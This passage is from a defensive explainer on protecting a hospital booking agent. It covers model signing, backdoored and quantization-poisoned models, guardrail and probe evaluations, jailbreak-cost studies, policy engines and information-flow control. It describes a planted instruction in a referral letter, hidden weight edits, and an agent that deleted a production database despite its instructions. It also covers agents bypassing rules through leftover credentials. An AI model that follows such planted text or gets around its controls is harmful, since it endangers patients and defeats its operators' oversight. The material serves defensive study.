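The count of zero describes the records, and the files themselves are often reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher. They reproduced only one from the published description. They then supplied two missing details: whether the compiler had combined the rounding steps, and which precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. With these, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary x86 processor, and five on an Arm processor. The remaining x86 failure came from an older version of the quantizing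 program, which adapts itself to the machine that builds it. Calibration files are harder to reproduce. Recomputing one from the same text gave slightly different values throughout, so publishers need to release the file itself.

An attacker can hide changes to a model within the small numerical differences that a hospital might accept as harmless rounding. In a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a checker that had to allow for unknown build settings could miss about two million small, scattered changes. Targeted changes are more dangerous. By slightly editing the numbers for a single word, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. A similar edit failed on another of their three test sentences, so this kind of attack does not always work.

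Checking a sample of the file doesn't help much either. If an attacker has changed m of N blocks and the hospital recomputes k blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one changed block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one block in a million is bad and the hospital checks 10,000, the chance is 1%.

Exact comparison avoids these problems and is easy to make possible. With a recent version of the program, one compiler setting produced identical files on both kinds of processor for every format tested. In the one model whose quality the researchers measured, the setting raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference within the noise. The setting was not yet the default in September 2026. Until publishers adopt it and record their settings, the hospital's safest course is to download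 the signed original, quantize it on its own machine and sign the result.

### Templates and wrappers

Files other than the weights also shape a model's answers. A template arranges the system prompt and the user's request into the form the model expects, and a wrapper, a short program around the model, may edit the reply before anyone sees it. These files are small and easy to change, and developers often copy them from examples.

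*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes a wrapper that altered a model's replies only when the wrapper contained a hidden marker and a separate configuration file held matching values. Neither file looked suspicious alone. When the weights were signed but these two files were not, the altered behaviour still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases on the five main models tested. Signing the complete set of files blocks the attack, because the edited wrapper no longer matches its digest.

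The percentages deserve some caution. Without any defence, the rate was 91% to 100%, and it is unclear why signing unaltered weights should reduce it at all. Arif and colleagues attribute variation in the results to the way their tests displayed, parsed and filtered replies. Their hidden version also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, and an outsider who can only upload files may be unable to put one there. The tests inserted harmless changes, such as a banner or a disclaimer. Whatever the exact rate, a wrapper at the hospital that changed "urgent" to "routine" in the model's output would do harm while the weights passed every check.

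OpenSSF's signing format can cover templates and wrappers if the developer lists them. A GGUF file contains its template, so a signature on the whole file also protects the template. Neither signature covers the hospital's own wrapper, so the hospital has to sign it along with the rest of its application.

### Valid signatures on poisoned models

A developer signs whatever the training process produces. If an attacker has planted training examples that teach the model a backdoor, the developer may unknowingly sign the poisoned weights, and the hospital's check will then succeed on every file.

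The attack on the data can be practical. Gan and Ghodsi cite research on public datasets that are lists of web addresses. When the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Signing the data would expose this substitution, because the new content would not match the original digests. It would not help if the content was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

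In 2024 a backdoor turned up in xz-utils, a widely used compression tool. McCann cites this precedent from ordinary software as proof that signed packages are still vulnerable when an attacker deceives the person who holds the key.

Repeating the quantization doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and Tsai describe earlier research in which an attacker prepares a model that behaves normally at full precision but harmfully once someone quantizes it. Everyone after the attacker acts honestly, so the signature is valid and the recomputed file matches. When Liu and Tsai ran the published code for one such attack on a small model, it did not work, so it is unclear how widely the attack applies. But the hospital should at least run its safety tests on the quantized version it will use, rather than rely on results for the original.

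Provenance is more useful after a problem is discovered. If researchers find that a dataset was poisoned, a hospital with signed records of its model's training data can check within minutes whether the model was trained on that dataset, instead of having to ask the developer and trust the answer.

The hospital could also unknowingly poison its own model by fine-tuning it on old referral letters, since anyone able to send it letters could have planted malicious examples among them. It would then sign the poisoned model with its own key.

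## Runtime guardrails and model firewalls

Signature checks end when the model loads. After that, the hospital's system processes text that nobody has signed or approved, such as a clerk's request or a family doctor's letter. A guardrail is a runtime check that evaluates the content of a model's inputs or outputs and may block or change them. A model firewall is a product or gateway that applies guardrails to all traffic between users, models and tools.

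### Guardrails, refusals and rules

A guardrail runs separately from the model and can still act after the model has gone wrong. A model's own refusals are part of the model, so they don't count as guardrails here. A network firewall is also separate, but it controls which machines may connect and what kind of traffic they may exchange, so it would deliver a malicious letter from an approved mail server. A policy engine applies explicit rules about actions, such as whether the agent may cancel an appointment, without needing to interpret the wording of a letter.

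*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) sorts such controls by two properties. A rule can be strict or fuzzy, and its enforcement can be hard (it always gives the same result) or soft (it relies on a machine learning model that sometimes errs). Ordinary software can exactly enforce a strict rule, such as a list of forbidden words, but only a trained model can apply a fuzzy one, such as "prevent hateful speech". Most guardrails deal with fuzzy rules, so their enforcement can only be soft.

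Soft enforcement is a mistake where hard enforcement exists. Baracaldo describes an agent that deleted a production database even though its instructions clearly told it to change nothing. The instructions were only a request to the model, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. By the same reasoning, a line in the hospital's system prompt telling the model to ignore commands in letters may help, but it is not a guardrail because it works only if the model follows it.

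Developers of the largest models combine these measures. In its account of preparing its Astra model for release, OpenAI lists the model's refusals, classifiers around it and later detection of abuse as separate layers.

### Where the checks sit

A check on user input scans only what the clerk types. That text is short, so the check takes little compute, but it misses the model's other sources of input. Cisco's product had this limitation.

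For the hospital, the check on documents matters most because outsiders write the letters. Anthropic says on a help page that the classifiers for its Claude Opus 5 model review everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so a document can trigger them even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

The filter also needs to check tool results. The booking system's reply goes back into the prompt and may include a free-text note that someone else wrote. An agent that calls ten tools gives the filter ten more texts to check, so delays too short to notice in a chat can add up.

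An output filter examines the text a model produces, regardless of what caused it, so it can stop patient details from leaving the system even if every earlier check failed. However, users usually see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter must either assess unfinished text or delay the answer until it is complete.

Many guardrail products check one message at a time. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) compared seven guardrail products and projects as of mid-2025, including Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's LlamaFirewall, and found that only NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails tracked a conversation across turns. The products may have changed since, and Patil was arguing for a rival design. Chu considers input and output filtering sufficient for a model without memory but not for an agent, which may act on a stored instruction weeks later.

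### Four kinds of filter

**Pattern rules** look for fixed sequences of characters. A rule for US social security numbers, for example, matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. The rule adds negligible delay, and a reviewer can read it and predict exactly what it will do. But it misses anything that does not fit the pattern, and it cannot distinguish a real number from an invented one in a training manual.

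**Trained classifiers** are models that learn from labelled examples to score text, and the system acts when a score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. An input classifier has to finish before the model can safely begin its answer, while an output classifier can run as the model writes. Classifiers tend to miss content unlike their training examples.

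**A language model as judge** receives a description of what to look for, reads the text and returns a verdict. The hospital could add a new rule in minutes by editing the description. This is usually the slowest method, because a second large model must process the whole text and may reason at length before answering. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of the service. The judge also has the same flaw as the model it protects, because it too receives its instructions and the letter as a single sequence of tokens. Baracaldo advises against having a model guard itself.

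**Probes** use the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token on the way to an answer. In the simplest kind, the score for one token is

score = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed x, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or some 21,000 times as many. The extra delay is therefore close to zero.

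The hospital can attach a probe to its open-weight model because it has access to the activations. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally does not have that access, and depends on the developer to provide a probe. Probes can fail on text that differs from their training data, and a difference in length alone may be enough to cause a failure.

### Short attacks in long texts

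Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes and judges on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They also tested them on harmless requests, both ordinary programming tasks and legitimate security questions that resembled attacks. The table shows four of the filters they compared.

| Filter | Harmless coding requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Plain attacks missed | Attacks in long texts missed | Adaptive attacks missed |
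|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long text. To see why, suppose a letter of 2,000 tokens contains a malicious sentence of 20 tokens. Before the conversion by σ, the probe gives each of those 20 tokens a score of 5 and every other token −1. The average is

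(20 × 5 − 1,980 × 1) / 2,000 = −0.94,

which is well on the harmless side of zero. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. Here that would be 5, and the filter would flag the letter.

Using the highest score can cause false alarms on long texts, because they contain more passages that could score high by accident. One probe built on this principle flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. Those prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so the problem would be much smaller for a referral letter, but a patient's complete file might be long enough for it to return.

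A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive test uses attacks designed to get past the defence. Adaptive attacks succeed far more often than static ones, and the selected probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5% when it faced them. A hospital comparing products should therefore ask whether an advertised detection rate came from a static or an adaptive test.

A probe can decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

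### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The most extensive test of a classifier by a developer concerns a narrower danger, that a model will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wants to prevent this even if the user finds a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. It trained the first version of its classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" that sets out which content is harmful and which is permissible. When the threat changes, its staff can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

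That version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real requests, which made it hard to deploy widely. Their team at Anthropic changed the design in three steps:

1. An exchange classifier replaces the separate pair. It judges the answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own.
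2. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one. Passing an exchange on is not a refusal, so the small classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users.
3. A probe takes over the screening and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges. For these, the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger classifier.

The probe must give a score after every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent words, and ordinary training would push the probe to give those words intermediate scores. This problem affects any filter that works on unfinished text. To address it, Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a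 single odd word would not stop an answer.

For each system, testers looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk failure if it worked on more than five of the questions and the answers had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation (first row = 100) | High-risk failures found | Real requests refused |
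|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first row describes a later implementation of the original design, which is why its refusal rate is below 0.38%. If that implementation still added 23% to the computation, the final system would add less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues measured added computation, not added time, so the percentage increase in a user's wait could differ.

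The fall in cost is the clearest result. The failure counts are too small to rank the last three systems, because a system with one failure could easily have had three by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The last step raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.050%.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. The two-stage system had also passed this test, but experts outside the reward programme later used automated tools and substantial effort to find methods that worked on all eight. Anthropic designed the classifiers, chose the questions and reported the results, so outside tests deserve particular attention.

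### One real alarm in 106

The refusal rates look tiny, but attacks may be rarer still. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million requests there are 100 attacks, of which the filter flags 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 106. In general,

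P(attack | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of requests that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Improving detection barely changes this result. Even if a filter caught every attack, only about 1 in 101 of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise that to about 1 in 6. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds accordingly, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

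If the hospital received 500 letters a day, the filter in the example would raise about five false alarms a day and catch an attack roughly every three weeks. A clerk who had checked a hundred harmless letters might not look closely at the next one. Nobody knows how many hospital letters contain attacks, and if it is fewer than 1 in 10,000, an even smaller share of the alarms will be real.

How much a false alarm affects the user depends on what the system does next. Anthropic's post on the biology safeguards of its Fable 5 model says that flagged requests go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Still, Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards at launch "a little too trigger-happy", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work, according to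 Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Anthropic at first kept some of Fable 5's other safeguards invisible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly and cause very few false alarms. It then reversed the decision and apologised, because users should know when a safeguard has acted. The hospital has an even stronger reason to make its safeguards visible, since a doctor needs to know if a filter has held back a letter.

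A filter can also flag a doubtful message for review instead of blocking it. In Patil's simulation of a government chatbot, four layers of filtering detected 72.9% of attacks and gave false alarms on 13.8% of harmless messages. The false-alarm rate fell to 2.9% when the system flagged doubtful messages instead of blocking them, but someone still had to review the flags. The evidence is weak because one researcher designed, simulated and evaluated the system, though Patil does report that detection was only 47% on JailbreakBench, a public set of test requests, compared with 70% on similar scenarios written for the study.

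### The price of getting through

Defenders of guardrails accept that a determined attacker may get through, but they argue that filters make attacks require more effort and that failed attempts leave evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, supports the first part of the reply. The government institute had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of malicious request, for every system it had tested, but the effort required varied widely. For two leading models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The institute credits such gains to additional safeguards, including classifiers like Anthropic's.

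Protection was much weaker for other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, compares 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The hospital therefore can't assume that switching to a newer model will improve its defences.

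Later test results have been mixed. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

The non-profit research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000 for either model. These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise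 increased the number of successful methods about tenfold.

A higher price deters people whose expected gain is small. Someone who wants an earlier appointment will not spend $14,000 on it, but a criminal who wants thousands of patient records might. The attacker also pays only once to find a successful method, and can reuse it until the defenders notice and respond.

Whether they notice depends on how they handle alarms. OpenAI describes a demanding procedure for monitoring its own agents during training and tests. The most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With only one real alarm in 106, this rule would constantly interrupt a hospital's bookings. A smaller organisation could still keep each flagged letter with its sender and arrival time, so that an investigator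 could link attempts from the same source.

The institute found open-weight models much harder to safeguard, and Davies puts the difference at about 15 times. One reason is that anyone who runs such a model can switch off its monitors. This matters less for the hospital, because the person who sends a letter does not control the hospital's server. But that person can download the same model and study it in private, without leaving the evidence defenders rely on.

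### A planted instruction in a referral letter

The tests by Anthropic, Google and FAR.AI measured how well safeguards stop people from misusing a model. The hospital faces a different problem, because its clerk is honest and the malicious instructions are in the letter. The published rates therefore can't predict how many planted instructions a filter would catch, though the way the safeguards work gives some indication.

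Suppose a letter contains a hidden sentence telling any software that reads it to move other patients and book this one first. A pattern rule would catch it only if the wording matched a known phrase. A classifier trained on planted instructions has a better chance, since doctors rarely address their letters to software. A probe could also respond to the sentence, unless it averages the score over the whole letter. A judge model could be asked whether any passage tries to instruct a computer, but it has to read the hidden sentence to answer, and the sentence may influence its verdict.

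A second letter might falsely state that the patient's case is urgent. No filter can detect the lie from the text, because honest doctors write the same words every day and whether they are true depends on the patient's condition. Someone would have to check the patient's record or telephone the doctor.

The output check would probably pass both bookings, because the agent's command contains a patient number, a clinic and a date, but nothing that shows why the agent chose that date.

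A general-purpose model firewall may also be designed to detect other threats. Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 inspect files, but they cover cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced language models and attempts to copy a model's abilities. A false booking request fits none of these categories, while a genuine letter about a dangerous infection might resemble the biology cases. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

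The hospital should therefore test any filter on its own past letters and count false alarms on urgent letters separately. If the filter has learned to treat phrases such as "first available appointment" as suspicious, its false alarms will affect the patients who most need prompt care. The test also needs enough letters. If a filter flags none of n harmless letters, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 3/n, so it would need 300 such letters to support a claim of 1% and 6,000 for 0.05%.

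A flagged letter should go promptly to a staff member, who can make the booking by hand. If the filter misses a letter, the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If a rule outside the model prevents the agent from moving other patients' appointments, whoever wrote the hidden sentence can gain at most an open slot.

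## Policy engines: deciding what an agent may do

A rule against moving other patients' appointments is useful only if text in a letter can't make the agent break it. The hospital can enforce the rule with a policy engine, which runs outside the model.

A policy engine has two parts. The decision point checks a description of each proposed action against the rules. The enforcement point sits between the agent and its tools, sends each proposed action to the decision point, and carries out only the approved ones. In the hospital, the enforcement point could be a small program that holds the only connection from the agent to the booking system.

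The connection that enforces the rules has to be the agent's only one. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual design without measurements, gives three conditions for guaranteeing that the rules are enforced: a correct enforcement point on every path by which an agent can act, intact keys, and an executed action identical to the one that was checked. If the agent can find a database password left over from testing, it can bypass the rules and change appointments directly. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* adds that the control must be in place before the agent starts. If the check is just another tool, the agent can act without calling it.

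A policy engine evaluates facts about an action, such as the tool, the patient and the slot, whereas a guardrail estimates whether a text is malicious. The same facts and rules always give the same answer, however persuasive the letter was. That answer can still be wrong, and a badly written rule will repeat the same error each time.

### A rule for the hospital's agent

The hospital could write its rule in Rego, the language of a policy engine called Open Policy Agent:

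```rego
package booking

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "book_appointment"
    input.patient in input.new_referrals
    input.clinic == "cardiology"
    input.slot_status == "free"
}
```

The policy engine returns "deny" unless all four conditions in the braces hold. The agent supplies the tool, the patient, the clinic and the time. The enforcement point has to look up the list of new referrals and the slot's status for itself, because a hijacked agent could report that a taken slot was free.

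| Fact | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | book_appointment | book_appointment |
| Patient | 4471, on the list of new referrals | 4471, on the list of new referrals |
| Clinic | cardiology | cardiology |
| Time | Tuesday, 10:00 | Monday, 9:00 |
| Status of the slot | free | taken |
| Decision | allow | deny |

In the second request, a hidden sentence has led the agent to ask for Monday's first appointment, which belongs to someone else. The last condition fails, so the engine denies the request by default. It would also deny a call to a cancellation tool, because no rule allows one.

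Besides allowing or denying an action, some engines can ask a person to decide. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows a Rego policy for an agent that posts messages to a chat channel. The policy allows the message if nothing untrusted influenced the agent, or if every member of the channel is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, it normally asks the user and lists the members who are not already allowed to read the content.

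### Labels that follow the data

The hospital's rule doesn't check why the agent chose a slot. If a hidden sentence contains an instruction to book an appointment tomorrow and tomorrow has a free slot, all four conditions hold. Information-flow control addresses this by tracking which data influenced each action.

Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything computed from x and y receives the label

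ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. A result with one untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. Suppose the clerk and the cardiologist may read one letter, and the clerk and the oncologist another. A summary of both has the readers

{clerk, cardiologist} ∩ {clerk, oncologist} = {clerk}.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in FIDES, a Microsoft system that checks the labels before each tool call against two basic rules. For a consequential action, such as a booking, the decision to call the tool must be trusted, and in the strictest version the arguments must be trusted too. The agent may send a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its content.

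Applied naively, the first rule would stop the hospital's agent almost at once. The model reads its whole conversation before each step, so a single letter in the conversation makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES gets around this by hiding the letter from the main model:

1. When a tool returns a letter, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
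2. The main model asks a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the reason for the referral. FIDES stores the answer in another untrusted variable.
3. The main model calls the booking tool and refers to the variable by name. FIDES fills in the content and checks the labels.

The hidden sentence can corrupt the extracted reason, but it can't lead the main model to cancel an appointment, because the main model never reads it. The hospital must still decide which arguments may come from untrusted text. The free-text reason for the referral could, but the patient number should come from the clerk's list.

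Sometimes the main model needs information from a letter, for example to choose a clinic. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed list and show the main model only that answer. With eight clinics, an attacker controls at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of what the main model sees. That is too little to carry an instruction, but the attacker could still get a patient sent to the wrong clinic.

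Google DeepMind's CaMeL fixes the plan before the system reads any untrusted text. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy written as a Python function checks these tags before each tool call.

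The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that this worked reasonably well only after the researchers added the exact format of each tool's output to its description, which they consider a modest, one-time job. The plan also can't change in response to what a letter says, and that restriction is harder to get around. FIDES, by contrast, can let its main model read the letter and then limit what that model does next.

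### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. The table gives their results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They measured task completion without attacks, and counted successful attacks after checking the benchmark's results by hand.

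| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the checks switched off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, about as many as the best filter in the comparison. Hiding text in variables therefore isn't enough if the main model can open them.

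The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a hospital has no list of where attacks will appear. They also didn't count attacks that only altered a text, so a letter that made the quarantined model return an empty summary would not appear in the table. FIDES doesn't hide the sequence of actions either, so an outsider who sees the agent contact the oncology clinic learns something about the patient without reading the letter.

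The loss of useful work is large, with average completion across the four settings falling from 84% to 50%. Many of the failures were intended, especially in banking, where tasks often ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Unfortunately, the hospital's task is similar. When a family doctor writes "please see this patient within two weeks", the agent is supposed to arrange it. A stronger model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

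*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss on AgentDojo at up to 30% for CaMeL and FIDES together. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the gap in banking and Slack is about 46 percentage points.

### Later improvements

Kolluri and colleagues, a Microsoft-led group that includes several of the FIDES researchers, object that such comparisons unfairly favor the unprotected agent, because many companies require a person to approve every consequential action. Under that rule, with OpenAI's o3-mini, the unprotected agent completed 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks without an approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

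Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It uses the same checks as FIDES but tells the main model about the labels and rules so the model can plan around them. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data once instead of approving each action based on it. For example, if a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user confirms the email and the agent does all ten. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

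These figures assume that the person approves every legitimate request and rejects every attack. Endorsement makes that assumption more important, because a clerk who endorses a letter with a hidden sentence gives that sentence the same trust as the rest of the letter.

Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's program before it runs. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of its possible paths and tests each path against rules about the order of events. For the hospital, one such rule might be

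Always(cancelled(patient) ⇒ Eventually(rebooked(patient))).

CaMeL can't naturally express this rule, because it checks one tool call at a time and a cancellation may be acceptable if a new booking follows. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends the model a description of the path and prompts it for a corrected program. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by other researchers, builds an agent similar to CaMeL on a formally verified interpreter. It reports holes in CaMeL's defences and finds that some kinds of task are possible only with weaker defences. It covers only AgentDojo's banking tasks and some of CaMeL's policies.

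A good model can also make a weak policy engine look effective, because the model resists many attacks on its own. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this by inserting the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. A hospital could test its own rules this way without writing a letter that persuades the model.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available to developers as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework. It lists a risky default among the limitations. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted and public. In the hospital, one unlabelled tool for reading letters would undo the protection.

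### Credentials, sandboxes and outgoing traffic

An agent that can run arbitrary commands could find a password on the machine and connect directly to the database, bypassing the booking tool and the enforcement point. The hospital therefore needs controls on the agent's environment, starting with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an attempt to secure nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents could run commands, read and write files, and contact outside services. An audit by an AI agent found 12 keys for outside services in a start-up file on one agent's machine, including keys to the company's code repository and its AI model provider. On two machines, any program could read the file that held the agent's stored credentials. The auditing agent fixed the four most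 serious findings the same day. The company also designed a new architecture with four parts.

**Credential isolation.** The agent holds no keys. It sends each request to a proxy, a separate program that adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. Someone who hijacks the agent can misuse the proxy while the hijacking lasts but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The proxy can also limit the number, size and destination of requests. NVIDIA also recommends short-lived credentials. The hospital could issue one valid for ten minutes and only for new cardiology bookings, so a stolen copy would soon be useless.

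**Sandboxing.** Each agent runs in gVisor, a Google sandbox that intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system. A malicious command can damage the agent's own files but should not reach other agents or the host machine. Maiti puts the added delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection, which is negligible compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to answer.

**Limits on outgoing traffic.** Each agent can contact only the destinations on its list, so an injected command to send patient records to an unlisted address would fail. But some agents' lists include Telegram and Slack, where an attacker may also have an account. Labels could help here because they restrict which data can be sent as well as where.

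**Marking untrusted text.** The prompt identifies the sender of each message and marks documents and tool results as untrusted. Maiti calls this the most brittle part because it works only if the model respects the marks.

The evidence for the whole design is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Maiti presents the architecture as deployed, but later calls the version with all four parts the "current migration target". The machines in use in March 2026 still kept credentials in local files and did not have gVisor. The summary also describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover about five weeks.

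Maiti claims that the design covers nine of eleven cases from an earlier study in which researchers attacked similar agents. Maiti reached that count by matching each case to a control on paper, without repeating the attacks. One of the nine appears to be a case of two agents helping each other, with nothing to defend against. Maiti founded a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the audit's findings are embarrassing enough to be believable. They also show how an ordinary configuration mistake can let an agent get around its rules.

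### Does only enforcement outside the model count as security?

NVIDIA, Microsoft and Baracaldo all want hard limits to sit outside the model. The case for this has four premises:

1. Anyone who can put text in front of a model may be able to control what it does.
2. Attackers choose their text and can try again, so a security control must withstand the worst input as well as the typical one.
3. System prompts, safety training and filters based on language models all depend on how a model responds to text.
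4. A check outside the model, which the agent can neither avoid nor change, does not depend on that response.

It follows that only the outside check puts a firm limit on what an attacker can do through the agent.

The first premise is well supported. Kolluri and colleagues cite research that defeated a combination of two trained defences in every attempt, and twelve other defences about as easily. The third premise also applies to the harness, the software that runs the model's loop and manages its tools, if the agent can modify it. The agents in Maiti's study could edit their own operating instructions. The fourth premise holds only under Goujon's conditions, and the forgotten keys show how easily an organisation can fail to meet them.

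The second premise is the most open to dispute. Content filters only make an attack harder, but so do many accepted security measures, such as door locks. The argument therefore shows that filters can't guarantee a limit, not that they are worthless. NVIDIA accepts this and considers both kinds of control necessary, but only the one outside the agent authoritative. It also develops OpenShell, a product that enforces rules outside the agent, so it benefits if customers share this view.

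Even a perfectly enforced rule covers only what its author thought of and could state exactly. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that nobody can define algorithmically what makes a general-purpose system's answer correct or useful. An assistant asked for a user's next meeting might reply that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Similarly, the hospital can write the rule "book only free slots" but not "book the appointment this patient needs".

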